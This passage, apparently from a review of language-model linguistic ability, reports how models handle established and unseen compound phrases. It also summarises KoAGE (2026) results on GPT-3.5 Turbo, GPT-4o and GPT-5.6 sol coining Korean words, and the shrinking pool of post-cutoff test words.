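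Llama 3 70B judged phrases missing from C4 as accurately as common ones. The conclusion that language models record which words a phrase contains but little about how they combine was fair for BERT in 2020, but it doesn't hold for this model. Language models had nearly solved the task of paraphrasing established English compounds by 2023.

The low scores on the distinction test come from 2024 models, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Newer models do much better on at least one related skill. *KoAGE* (2026) tests whether models know, learn and coin new Korean words. In its coining test, GPT-3.5 Turbo formed a word in an estimated 0 to 13 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 9 to 39 percent and GPT-5.6 sol in 83 to 100 percent, with 19 to 25 cases per model. GPT-5.6 sol also judged the answers, but Claude Opus 5 agreed with its decisions in 96.8 percent of sessions.

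Testing models on recent words gets harder with each new model. *KoAGE* divides its words into earlier and later ones for each model, apparently by when the model's training data end. In one task, 1,474 of 2,405 words counted as later for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 82 of 2,504 did for GPT-5.6 sol. With so few words, the margin of error grows to about 8 points.
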